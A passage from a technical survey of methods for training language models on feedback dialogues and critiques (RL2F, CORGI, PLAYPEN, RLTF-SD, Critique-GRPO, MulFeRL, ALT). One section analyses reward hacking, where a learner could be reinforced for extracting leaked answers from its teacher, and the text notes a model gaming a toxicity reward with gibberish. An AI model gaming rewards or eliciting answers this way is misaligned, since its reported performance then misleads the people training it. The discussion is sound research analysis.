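Cook and colleagues compared training on dialogues with three kinds of training on single answers: supervised training on problems and their solutions, GRPO with eight answers per problem, and GRPO with 32. They included the 32-answer version because a four-round dialogue can contain four times as many answers as a single attempt. At test time, every model had the same teacher and the same number of rounds. The model trained on dialogues was no better at first answers than the one trained with 32 answers per problem, but it pulled further ahead with each round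 and kept improving beyond the four rounds used in training.

They also tried a supervised version that takes less compute. The untrained learner holds many dialogues, a filter keeps the successful ones, and training teaches the learner to imitate its own turns in them. This worked less well than reinforcement learning on fresh dialogues, and using ten-round dialogues instead of four-round ones made little difference. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* offers a possible explanation for why the longer dialogues helped so little. In its tests of untrained models, the second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58% of the improvement from ten attempts, and the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87%.

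Klissarov and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH, then tried a harder case, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a reasoning model, Flash writes out its thinking before it answers and often criticises its own work, so it might have little to gain from practising with a teacher. They trained it on private maths problems harder than those in Omni-MATH, and tested it on HardMath2, a set of applied maths problems written by students in a graduate class. With RL2F, Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro over several rounds, while reinforcement learning on single answers helped only slightly. Newer models have surpassed both of these 2025 Gemini models, so the gap between the two training methods matters more than the level either reached.

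### New tasks and new teachers

After training on maths alone, Flash used comments better in other subjects too. These are its scores on three tasks with a teacher, in percent:

| Task | Before training | Single-answer RL | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

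The average gain is about 7 points, but two-thirds of it comes from Linguini. The gains on the other two tasks are closer to 3 or 4 points.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested Flash on ten multi-round tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle, poker and navigating a maze. RL2F raised the average score by nearly 5 points and beat both the original model and single-answer training on seven of the ten. Again, most of the gain came from a few tasks. Scores rose by 19 points on a word-grouping puzzle, 12.5 on the maze and 8.5 on decoding circuits, but by an average of only about 1 point on the other seven. The paper's table of scores gives no margins of error. The results are good evidence that training on maths dialogues can help with other kinds of task, but weaker evidence that it teaches a general skill that helps everywhere.

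Cook and colleagues found transfer in both directions between maths and programming. They also used a test called Lost in Conversation, in which a simulated user reveals a problem one piece per round. The untrained Gemma solved 92.0% of the maths problems when given them whole and 62.7% when given them in pieces. Reinforcement learning on single answers raised the second figure only to 63.7%, while training on dialogues raised it to 69.9%. The simulated user adds information without correcting anything, so the trained model had learned something broader than how to respond to corrections.

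A good response to an incomplete problem is often to ask for what is missing, but models learned to do this only slowly through reinforcement learning. Cook and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called Q-priming. When the learner gave a wrong answer in round *t* of a practice dialogue, there was a 0.75^t probability that they replaced it with a question (75% in the first round and 32% in the fourth). The model wrote these questions with access to the solution so that they would be useful. After supervised training on these dialogues and then reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification on Lost in Conversation as before training.

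An untrained learner solved more problems at test time if a stronger model taught it. The teacher's strength made much less difference during training, as Cook and colleagues found when they trained learners with different teachers and then tested them all with Gemma 3 12B. A learner can therefore practise with a copy of itself, and what it learns from one model seems to work with another. Neither study tested the trained models with human teachers, whose comments might be shorter, vaguer or wrong.

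Earlier work had varied the critic more widely. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2024) used a method called CORGI to train models on tasks that each had their own automatic critic. One task was to finish a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word. Its critic returned a message explaining what was wrong and a score, with 0.8 for the right length and 0.2 for the right last word. The reward for a dialogue was the best score among up to four attempts, because a user could keep the best one. A bad first attempt therefore did not lower the reward if a later one succeeded.

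Bezalel and colleagues trained on five tasks together and tested on four others, each with a critic that the model had never met. One of these was to sort students into groups according to their preferences. The baseline learned from the same critics' scores, but made one attempt at a time and saw no comments. At test time, every model had the same number of attempts and received comments. These are the success rates in percent:

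| Model and training | Five training tasks | Four unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 68.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, scores only | 70.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CORGI | 74.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, scores only | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, CORGI | 90.8 | 85.2 |

The variety of critics seems to have mattered. Llama 2 models that practised with a single critic averaged 54.5% on the unseen tasks, slightly worse than with no training. Llama 3 gained only 1 point, though its score before training left little room for improvement.

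### Using a comment or just trying something else

In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, Flash without RL2F training gave the same wrong answer to a differential equation three times. It argued with the first hint and, after the second, repeated its answer without any visible thinking. The RL2F version changed its answer after each hint and got it right on the third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues describe the difference as *in-context plasticity*, the ability to change a prediction in response to new information in the conversation.

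A model that stops repeating its answers will do better even if it ignores the content of the comments. Giving every model the same number of rounds does not remove this advantage, because five different guesses are more likely to include a correct answer than the same guess made five times. To separate this effect from the use of feedback, the DeepMind studies would have needed to test their trained models with no comment beyond "try again", and neither reports doing so.

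Bezalel and colleagues ran a similar test on the sentence-completion task. They trained and tested a version of CORGI whose critic only marked the output as incorrect and asked for another attempt. This version still did considerably better than the untrained Llama 2 given the same uninformative feedback, so CORGI partly teaches the model how to retry well. The version with detailed comments did considerably better again, so the content of the comments mattered too.

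In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ten attempts without comments raised average accuracy on Omni-MATH by 20.7 points for models with no special training. Ten attempts with the best available teacher raised it by 36.9 points, so more than half of that improvement could have come from retrying alone.

Untrained models gained little from their own comments in that study, but training may make them more useful. In one version of RL2F, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the learner to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. At test time, this model did better with its own comments than with those of a teacher with access to the answer.

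### Games with fixed rules

Games are another way to build conversations with a checkable ending. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) collects fifteen games that language models play in words. In Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. In Wordle, the player is first told only to guess a five-letter word, and the problem becomes solvable only as the replies narrow down the possibilities. A program passes messages between the players, enforces the rules and calculates the score.

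The replies in these games are information to reason from, and nobody explains the learner's mistakes. The training signal is the score alone. PLAYPEN therefore tests whether practice in conversation helps without a teacher, and it also compares three ways of learning from the same games:

- Supervised training imitated 7,079 successful games played by many different models.
- Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, used pairs of good and bad examples and made the good one more likely relative to the bad one. One version paired whole dialogues, and another paired single turns that followed the same history.
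- GRPO had the learner play each game eight times and reinforced the better attempts.

Horst and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games and tested it on new rounds of those games, on the games it had not seen, and on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following. The game scores combine how often the model finished a game within the rules with how well it played:

| Training | Trained games | Unseen games | Knowledge and reasoning | Instruction following |
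|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| Supervised | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO on turns | 39.7 | 23.8 | 31.6 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

Supervised training by imitation doubled the score on familiar games but lowered almost every other score in the table. GRPO improved familiar games much less, but it was the only method that helped on unseen games, and it left other abilities roughly unchanged. Adding GRPO after imitation seems to have undone most of what the model had learned from imitation, since the score on familiar games fell from 40.1 to 24.3.

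Horst and colleagues conclude that learning by playing generalises better than imitation, which agrees with Cook and colleagues' comparison. But whether imitation fails may depend on the size of the model. Supervised training raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on unseen games from 47.4 to 54.4, though it still damaged the model's general knowledge. Horst and colleagues could not run GRPO at that size. The source of the examples may also matter. Cook and colleagues' supervised learner imitated its own successful dialogues instead of other models' games, and its score on problems revealed in pieces rose from 62.7% to 67.1%. Imitating text the model could have written itself probably disturbs its other abilities less.

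Horst and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the DPO results. The version that pairs single turns treats every turn in a successful game as good, although a player can win after a poor move.

### When the teacher gives the answer away

If a teacher that knows the solution reveals it, the learner is rewarded for copying and learns to wait for the answer or try to elicit it. Rare leaks could have a large effect, because GRPO gives the largest advantages to unusual successes. If seven of eight dialogues on a hard problem fail and the eighth succeeds because the teacher revealed the answer, that dialogue gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for a success on a problem that the learner solves half the time.

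The main safeguard in both DeepMind studies is an instruction to the teacher not to reveal the answer, which is a weak control when the learner has a reason to get around it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that tutors with such instructions often reveal the answer to a student determined to get it. Reinforcement learning could unintentionally produce such a student, because questions that extract the answer lead to a reward.

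Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaks by searching the teacher's comments for the solution and by asking another model to judge whether a comment revealed it. Their 0.3% figure comes from tests of Gemini and GPT models before any RL2F training. They do not report separately checking the training dialogues, where the learner could have discovered how to extract answers and the teacher was sometimes a much smaller model. Cook and colleagues report no check for leaks. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, the teachers in the main experiments did not have the solutions, partly because smaller models tend to reveal them.

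That study also included its own check, in which a judge found leaks in no more than 5% of teachers' replies. But a dialogue with ten attempts can contain nine replies. If 5% of replies leaked and leaks occurred independently, 37% of such dialogues would contain at least one leak. For a four-round training dialogue, the figure would be 14%.

Partial leaks are harder to define, and a check for the full solution can miss them. In the differential equation example, the correct answer was 1 + 1/√(x − t). Before reaching it, the trained model referred to a hint to reconsider whether the solution tends to 1, which is the first term of the answer. A human tutor might reasonably give the same hint, but it leaves the learner much less to work out.

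Most of RL2F's gain on tasks with a teacher came from Linguini, which is also where the teacher's private knowledge matters most. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, giving Gemma 4 teachers the answers raised their learners' accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI. The teachers may have needed the answers to diagnose mistakes in the language puzzles. But if RL2F had taught Flash to pick up hints about the answer, its largest gain would also be on Linguini.

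Some designs make feedback less likely to reveal the answer. Bezalel and colleagues' critics check whether an attempt meets the stated requirements and have no finished answer to reveal. In the DeepMind programming tests, the teacher sees test cases instead of a finished program, although a learner could still write code that passes only the tests included in the feedback. The rules of Taboo forbid leaks, and a program can check whether a clue contains a forbidden word.

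Leaks cannot explain all of the results. Copying a teacher's answer would not help Flash through a maze with no teacher present, or help Gemma with a simulated user who only reveals more of the question. Leaks could still account for part of the improvement in dialogues with a teacher who knows the solution. Testing the trained models with teachers who don't know the solution would show how much. Removing dialogues with leaks before each weight update would keep the learner from being rewarded for copying leaked answers.

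## Training the first answer on the revised answer

Most of the gains in the previous section came in later rounds, after a teacher had commented. Outside training there is often no teacher. Someone who asks a model for a proof or a short story usually wants the first answer to be good, and may not know enough to explain what is wrong with a bad one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study how comments seen only in training can improve the answers a model gives unaided. They concentrate on the kind of comment that people write and leave aside feedback from compilers and similar tools, which a finished model can still use.

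### Two things to maximise

Let x₀ be the original prompt, y₀ the first answer and c₀ the comment on it. The learner then sees a longer prompt, x₁, which contains all three, and writes its revision y₁. The reward R(x₀, y) measures how well an answer y deals with the original question. One natural goal is the total reward over a conversation of H rounds:

J_multi = E[ R(x₀, y₀) + R(x₀, y₁) + … + R(x₀, y_H−1) ]

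The goal that matters when nobody is there to comment is

J_single = E[ R(x₀, y) ], with y drawn from π( · | x₀)

The first term of J_multi is the same as J_single, so training on the total also trains the first answer. But the comment comes after the first answer and cannot affect that term. A learner can raise the later terms just by getting better at revising. As Song and colleagues point out, J_multi would still be a well-defined goal if meaningless text replaced every comment.

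In the experiments, the learner was Llama 3.1 8B and the critic was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The critic read the problem and the learner's answer, wrote up to 200 words of advice, and ended by stating whether the answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the learner got 35.2% of its first answers right after GRPO on two-round dialogues, compared with 37.3% after GRPO on single answers. With two-round training, it got 63.6% of its revisions right. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, the two kinds of training gave almost the same first-answer accuracy (38.4% and 38.5%), and 83.6% of revisions were correct.

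The one large exception was Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. Two-round training raised first-answer accuracy on this task to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single-answer training. The same weights produce both answers, so what a model learns while revising can carry over to its first attempt, but results on the other tasks suggest that this doesn't happen reliably.

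### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

The simplest remedy is to collect good revisions and train the model to produce them on the first try. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer and colleagues tried this on summaries. In a preliminary test of removing particular words from a text, only models with 175 billion parameters used feedback accurately. They reported that 100 pieces of human feedback were enough to bring GPT-3's summaries to roughly human level.

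The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), calls the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback, or ILF. It reports that the roughly human-level summaries came from combining ILF with learning from binary feedback. ILF alone still did better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries, even though the human summaries were of higher quality. This is probably because revisions of a model's own text are easier for it to imitate, which fits the comparison of imitation methods in the previous section.

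Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to programming:

1. The learner writes programs, and unit tests pick out the ones that fail.
2. A person explains in words what is wrong with a failed program and how to fix it.
3. A second model, trained to apply such comments, rewrites the program.
4. Unit tests discard any rewrite that still fails.
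5. Fine-tuning teaches the learner to produce the surviving programs from the task description alone.

One task was to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The learner's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, including any negative ones. The comment was that the program had to ignore negatives and zero, and the revision added a line to filter them out. After step 5, the learner should include that line without help.

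Chen and colleagues justify the method by imagining an ideal distribution over programs for each task t,

π\*(x) ∝ exp(β R(x, t)),

which gives more probability to better programs. ILF tries to minimise the KL divergence from this ideal to the learner, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Doing so is equivalent to supervised training on programs drawn from π\*. Nobody can draw from π\* directly, because that would require a supply of good programs, so ILF draws from a substitute distribution q, made up of failed programs that a comment helped to fix. In theory, each example should then carry a weight of π\*/q to correct for the substitution, but the algorithm simply fine-tunes on everything that passes the tests. On this reading, the purpose of a comment is to find better training examples. Once it has done that, ILF throws the comment away.

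The experiments used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a collection of 974 Python tasks for beginners. ILF raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 10 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 26% to 36%. It beat fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions by 14 points, so fine-tuning on those solutions seems to have lowered the share to about 22%. ILF also beat fine-tuning on repairs written by people.

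The result depended on the quality of the comments. When Chen and colleagues replaced human feedback with feedback from a language model, the final pass rate was far lower. Annotators wrote a comment and a repair for each of 195 examples. On average, each example took 27 minutes and cost $23. Annotators were told to choose failed programs that looked easy to fix, so the comments cover the easier mistakes.

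### Learning from good and bad revisions

ILF learns nothing from a revision that fails. Song and colleagues' main method, RLTF-SD (reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation), uses both kinds. For each prompt, the learner writes a group of first answers, the critic comments, and the learner revises. A checker or judge then scores each revision, and training applies

update = average over revisions of A(y₁) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

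The first factor, A(y₁), is the advantage of the revision y₁, and the second is the change in the weights that would make y₁ more likely as a reply to the original prompt x₀. The learner wrote y₁ after reading the comment, but the update changes the probability of y₁ given x₀ alone. RLTF-SD adds this update to ordinary reinforcement learning on the first answers and the revisions.

For the transfer to work, a revision has to read like a first answer. Training on a revision that begins by thanking the critic could teach the learner to do the same in first answers, before any critique has been given. The revision prompt therefore requires a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt.

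Imitation is the special case in which A(y₁) is the reward itself, 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. The update then amounts to fine-tuning on the correct revisions, which Song and colleagues call rejection sampling. ILF works the same way, except that a separate model writes the revisions. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives wrong revisions a negative advantage, so the learner can learn from them too.

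### Choosing the baseline

Standard GRPO would compare each revision's reward with the average reward in its group of revisions. This works badly when the comments are good. If the learner writes eight revisions, each with a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Those groups produce no update because their rewards are all equal, even though the learner may still be failing most of its first attempts. Better comments make the problem worse. At a 99% success rate, about 92% of groups would produce no update.

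Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the *first* answers, and here they do not divide by the standard deviation. If two of the eight first answers were correct, the baseline is 0.25. A correct revision then has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one an advantage of −0.25, however well the other revisions did. If the revisions are all correct, the updates disappear only when the first answers are all correct too, and then there is no improvement left to transfer to them.

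They also considered comparing each revision with the answer it revised. This comparison gives zero whenever both are correct, even though the revision may be a cleaner solution and the learner may still fail on other attempts. It is also usually noisier, because it relies on one first answer instead of the average of eight.

### Why the importance weights had to go

There is a mismatch in the update. It samples revisions from π( · | x₁) but changes π( · | x₀), and comments make some answers much more common than they would otherwise be. *Importance weighting* is the standard correction. If y₁ comes from π( · | x₁), then

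E[ π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁) × R(x₀, y₁) ] = J_single

provided that the learner could still write any of its possible first answers after reading a comment. If a solution has a probability of 20% with the comment and 1% without it, the ratio counts each appearance as one-twentieth. With these weights, the average update points exactly in the direction that improves J_single.

But the ratio multiplies across tokens. On problems from AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, Song and colleagues found that the two log-probabilities differed by an average of only 0.13 per token. Over a whole answer, the average difference was 142, a factor of roughly 10⁶². Nearly all such weights are practically zero, and an occasional enormous one dominates the estimate. Clipping the ratios, which limits how far they can stray from 1, did not make training stable enough, so RLTF-SD leaves the weights out.

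Song and colleagues accept the resulting bias, which they consider mild, in exchange for lower variance. But the bias may also be what makes the method useful. With exact weights, the average update would be the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, so the comments could affect only the noise. Solutions that the learner hardly ever finds alone would get almost no weight. Without the weights, a correct solution counts in full even if the learner found it only because of a comment.

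Dropping the weights also means that subtracting the baseline, the mean reward of the first answers, no longer leaves the average update unchanged. The baseline now sets the balance between imitating correct revisions and avoiding wrong ones. On a problem where every first answer fails, the baseline is zero, and this part of RLTF-SD is identical to imitating the correct revisions. It therefore differs from imitation only on problems that the learner can sometimes solve on the first answer.

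### Results on puzzles, maths and writing

All scores are for first answers, with no comments at test time. Puzzle and maths scores are percentages, and writing scores are out of 10. The name in brackets identifies the set of maths problems used for training.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, single answers | GRPO, two rounds | RLTF-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 |
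| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 |

RLTF-SD beats both forms of GRPO on every test, but the size of the gain varies widely. The gains on two of the puzzles are very large, even though the two-round GRPO baseline had the same critic. On MATH500, the gain over single-answer GRPO is only 2 to 4 points. The larger gain on AIME 2024 is 3 points, or about one of the test's 30 problems. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, whereas the maths tests differed more from the training problems. A related method, RLTF-FM,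 which trains the learner to predict the comments, did better than RLTF-SD on most of the puzzle and maths tests.

The writing results need more caution because a language model assigned the scores. Feedback Descent, which rewrites the learner's prompt without changing its weights, scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above both forms of GRPO. Much of the improvement in stories was therefore possible without training. On WritingBench, however, it scored below the untrained model.

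Song and colleagues also tested their design choices on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The usual GRPO baseline, two kinds of clipping, and rejection sampling all did worse than the full method. So did a version in which the critic's comment stated only whether the previous answer was correct. The learner still had a second attempt in that version, so the advice in the comments mattered.

Some published examples show what the learner was imitating. In Shortest Path, a model trained with ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. In one case, a comment corrected this answer by listing every square on a correct route, which the revision then followed. In a Knights and Knaves example, the revision proposes truth tables and tests for contradictions over 14 steps, carries out none of them, and then gives the right answer. RLTF-SD would make all 14 steps more likely, because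 the reward depends only on the answer.

### Saving comments for the hardest problems

Comments are most valuable where ordinary GRPO has nothing to work with. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, began by looking at what reinforcement learning had left unsolved. After training, Qwen2.5 7B still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. They gave it different comments on those failures and counted the questions for which it managed a correct revision:

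| Comment | Failed questions corrected |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The second row is surprising because the model could have copied the answer. The third row suggests that the model could correct most of its failures once it had an explanation of the mistake.

Critique-GRPO generates revisions only when every first answer to a question is wrong. It then adds a few of the revisions, preferring correct ones, to the group of first answers and compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the combined group. With eight failed first answers and one correct revision, the mean is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of about +0.89 and each failure gets about −0.11. As in RLTF-SD, training changes the probability of the revision given the original question alone.

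Zhang and colleagues also give extra weight to words in the revision to which the learner currently assigns low probability, whereas exact importance weights would do roughly the opposite. The researchers keep the number of revisions small because too much unfamiliar text can destabilise training.

On Qwen3 8B, Critique-GRPO scored about 4.5 points higher than GRPO on average across eight maths and science tests. Zhang and colleagues also report average gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points on Qwen models, but these seem to be relative to the models before training. When the learner wrote its own critiques, it solved 66.7% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, which is 16.7 points, or five problems, more than with GRPO.

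Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, also reserve comments for complete failures. They criticise earlier methods for spreading feedback over problems that do not need it, although the conference version of Critique-GRPO already has the same restriction. Their method allows two rounds of comments and learns from them differently:

1. The learner gives eight answers without any comment. If some are right and some wrong, MulFeRL makes an ordinary GRPO update. If all are right, it moves on.
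2. If all eight are wrong, the critic writes one comment for the whole group, naming the main mistake and the steps needed to fix it.
3. The learner writes eight new answers with the comment in a reserved slot inside its reasoning.
4. If the new group is mixed, MulFeRL applies GRPO to it. If all the new answers are wrong, the critic gets one more try, after which MulFeRL skips the problem.

That leaves the case in which all eight new answers are right, where GRPO would run into the same collapse that Song and colleagues avoided by changing the baseline. Li and colleagues pair each correct new answer, y⁺, with a randomly chosen failure from the round before, y⁻, and minimise

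loss = −log σ( τ × [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − γ ] )

where s(y) is the average log-probability per token that the learner gives to an answer, minus the same quantity for a fixed reference model. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, τ sets how sharply the loss responds, and γ is an optional margin. The loss falls as the correct answers gain probability relative to the failures, much as in DPO.

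MulFeRL calculates the probability of the new answers with the comment still in the prompt. It never directly trains the learner to give the corrected answer unprompted, so Song and colleagues' results might lead one to expect little improvement in first answers. Yet Li and colleagues tested their models without comments and found clear gains. These are the average scores on eight maths and science tests, in percent, after training with GPT-4o as the critic:

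| Learner | Untrained | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.3 | 61.2 | 63.7 | 68.4 |

The paired loss may be part of the explanation, since it lowers the probability of failed first answers in their original, comment-free context. Without it, Qwen2.5's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 24.0% to 19.7%. The reserved slot may also help, because it gives answers with a comment the same format as answers without one. Moving the comment into an ordinary prompt lowered scores by about 3 points on AIME 2024 and 1 on MATH-500. The comparison does not include RLTF-SD, so it is unclear whether keeping the comment in the prompt is better or worse than removing it. The comparison does give some independent support to Critique-GRPO, which also beat GRPO in a rival group's experiments, though by only 2 to 3 points.

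### The critic, the checker and the extra attempts

Li and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen3 4B with weaker critics. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Critic during training | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| The learner before training | 61.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 68.4 |

GRPO without any critic scored 61.2%. With the weakest critic, MulFeRL did no better than GRPO, while Critique-GRPO and two other methods that learn from comments scored 3 points below GRPO, so bad comments can be worse than none. When the critic was an untrained copy of the learner, MulFeRL kept about 60% of its advantage, but Critique-GRPO only matched GRPO. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain that Zhang and colleagues report from self-critique on AIME 2024, though different models and training set-ups may explain some of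 the difference.

A strong critic also makes it harder to tell where the improvement comes from. Song and colleagues' critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner and sometimes supplied the solution. When it does, the content of the learner's revision comes mostly from the critic, and RLTF-SD becomes an indirect way to distil a larger model. The main results do not include a learner trained on the critic's own solutions, which would have been a useful comparison. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger critic to use, so the self-critique results matter more for them.

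All of these methods also need a way to decide which revisions are good. For code, ILF uses unit tests. MulFeRL updates the learner only when a checker finds a correct answer, and RLTF-SD needs a score for every revision. Checking revisions protects the learner from some bad advice, because wrong answers that result from it are not reinforced. It also limits the methods to problems with a checkable answer or a trusted judge. One version of Critique-GRPO bases the reward on the critic's own verdict, so a single misjudgement can corrupt both the advice and the score.

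Finally, MulFeRL allows extra attempts, generating as many as 24 answers to a problem on which ordinary GRPO generates eight. If a learner solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 85% of groups. With 24 attempts and no comments, that falls to 62%, and with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*, to 27%. But if a comment raised the success rate to 30%, only 6% of groups of eight would have no correct answer.

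Li and colleagues' main ablation removes both the comments and the extra attempts. Qwen2.5 then loses 8 points on both AIME 2024 and MATH-500 and falls back to the GRPO scores, but the ablation cannot show how much of the loss comes from each change. Song and colleagues' version with uninformative comments is a better control, because the learner keeps its second attempt and loses only the advice.

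## Learning from the comment by conditioning on it or predicting it

RLTF-SD and similar methods train the learner on the revision that follows a critic's comment, while two other groups of methods train it on the comment itself. Given a prompt x and a comment c, *conditioning* trains the learner to write the answer y that received the comment, so that someone can later supply a favourable comment and get a matching answer. *Prediction* trains the learner to write c given x and y, so it learns to comment on its own answers as the critic would.

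Suppose a learner is given an equation to solve. It writes a long correct solution 30% of the time, a solution with a sign error 60% of the time, and a short correct solution 10% of the time. The critic's usual comments on these are "correct but verbose", "wrong sign in step 2" and "clear and correct". A 0/1 reward would give both correct solutions the same score.

### ALT: comments as labels

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, developed an early form of conditioning called ALT. It built on a method called Quark, which sorts answers into five bands by their reward and puts a special token for the band in front of the prompt. ALT uses words instead of tokens:

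1. The learner answers a set of prompts, and a reward model or a language model labels each answer.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the learner to produce each answer when its label comes before the prompt.
3. The learner answers new prompts with the best label in front of them. These answers get labels of their own, and the cycle repeats.

With ALT's labels for summaries, "clear and correct" might become "Excellent", "correct but verbose" might become "Good", and "wrong sign in step 2" might become "Horrible". The last label would indicate that the third solution was bad, but not where it went wrong.

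In one experiment, ALT made GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, less toxic. Abadal Lloret and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, recorded the worst toxicity score, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.082 for ALT, 0.148 for Quark and 0.218 for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time). The comparison with PPO probably overstates ALT's advantage, because the PPO figure came from earlier work and Google had since changed the toxicity classifier. When the researchers rescored Quark's model with the newer classifier, its average fell from 0.196 to 0.148. ALT also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the learner could lower its toxicity by writing gibberish.

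On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred ALT to PPO half the time and Quark to PPO 36% of the time. ALT used 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000, but ALT sampled 96 summaries for each prompt, so it did not necessarily save computation. ALT and Quark learned from the same reward model and the same five bands, so the difference in their results suggests that it helps to use words whose meaning the model has already learned, such as "Excellent".

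Both experiments turned a number into a word or two, so they hardly tested learning from comments. When GPT-3.5 wrote unrestricted comments on the summaries, ALT failed. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to PPO's only 33% of the time, and to those of the model before training 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that the comments were unreliable, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. If a summary is as likely to get "covers the main points" as "misses the main points", the comment carries no information about the summary, so training doesn't teach the model to use it. GPT-3.5 was more consistent when it had to choose one of four fixed labels for a chatbot's replies. Training on those labels halved the number of replies that GPT-3.5 classed as harmful.

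### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, returned to unrestricted comments with a newer critic, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Their *feedback-conditional policy*, or FCP, aims at the distribution

P(y | x, c) = π_ref(y | x) × p(c | x, y) / Σ over y′ of π_ref(y′ | x) × p(c | x, y′)

where π_ref is the learner before training and p(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic makes comment c on answer y. This is Bayes' rule. It starts with the answers the learner already gives and favours those most likely to have earned the comment.

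Critics make mistakes, so suppose that ours says "clear and correct" about every short correct solution, 20% of the long ones and 10% of those with a sign error. The last two columns below show how often the learner would write each solution when asked for one that is "clear and correct":

| Solution | Before training | Chance of "clear and correct" | After the offline stage | After one online round |
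|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 30% | 20% | 27% | 10% |
| Sign error | 60% | 10% | 27% | 5% |
| Short, correct | 10% | 100% | 45% | 85% |

The learner cannot sample from P(y | x, c) directly, because the critic comments only on finished answers and so cannot guide the learner from one word to the next. But it can learn to approximate the distribution by maximising

E[ log π(y | x, c) ]

over its own answers and the critic's comments on them. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with the comment placed before the question. In the *offline stage*, the learner trains on all three pairs in the example. It learns to make a sign error when the prompt contains "wrong sign in step 2", which is harmless as long as nobody asks for that.

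In the *online stage*, the learner answers new questions with a favourable comment in the prompt. The critic then comments on each answer, and the learner trains on the answer paired with that comment. If the learner was asked for a "clear and correct" solution but made a sign error, the training example pairs its solution with "wrong sign in step 2". Training therefore makes an answer more likely under the favourable comment only if the critic praised it.

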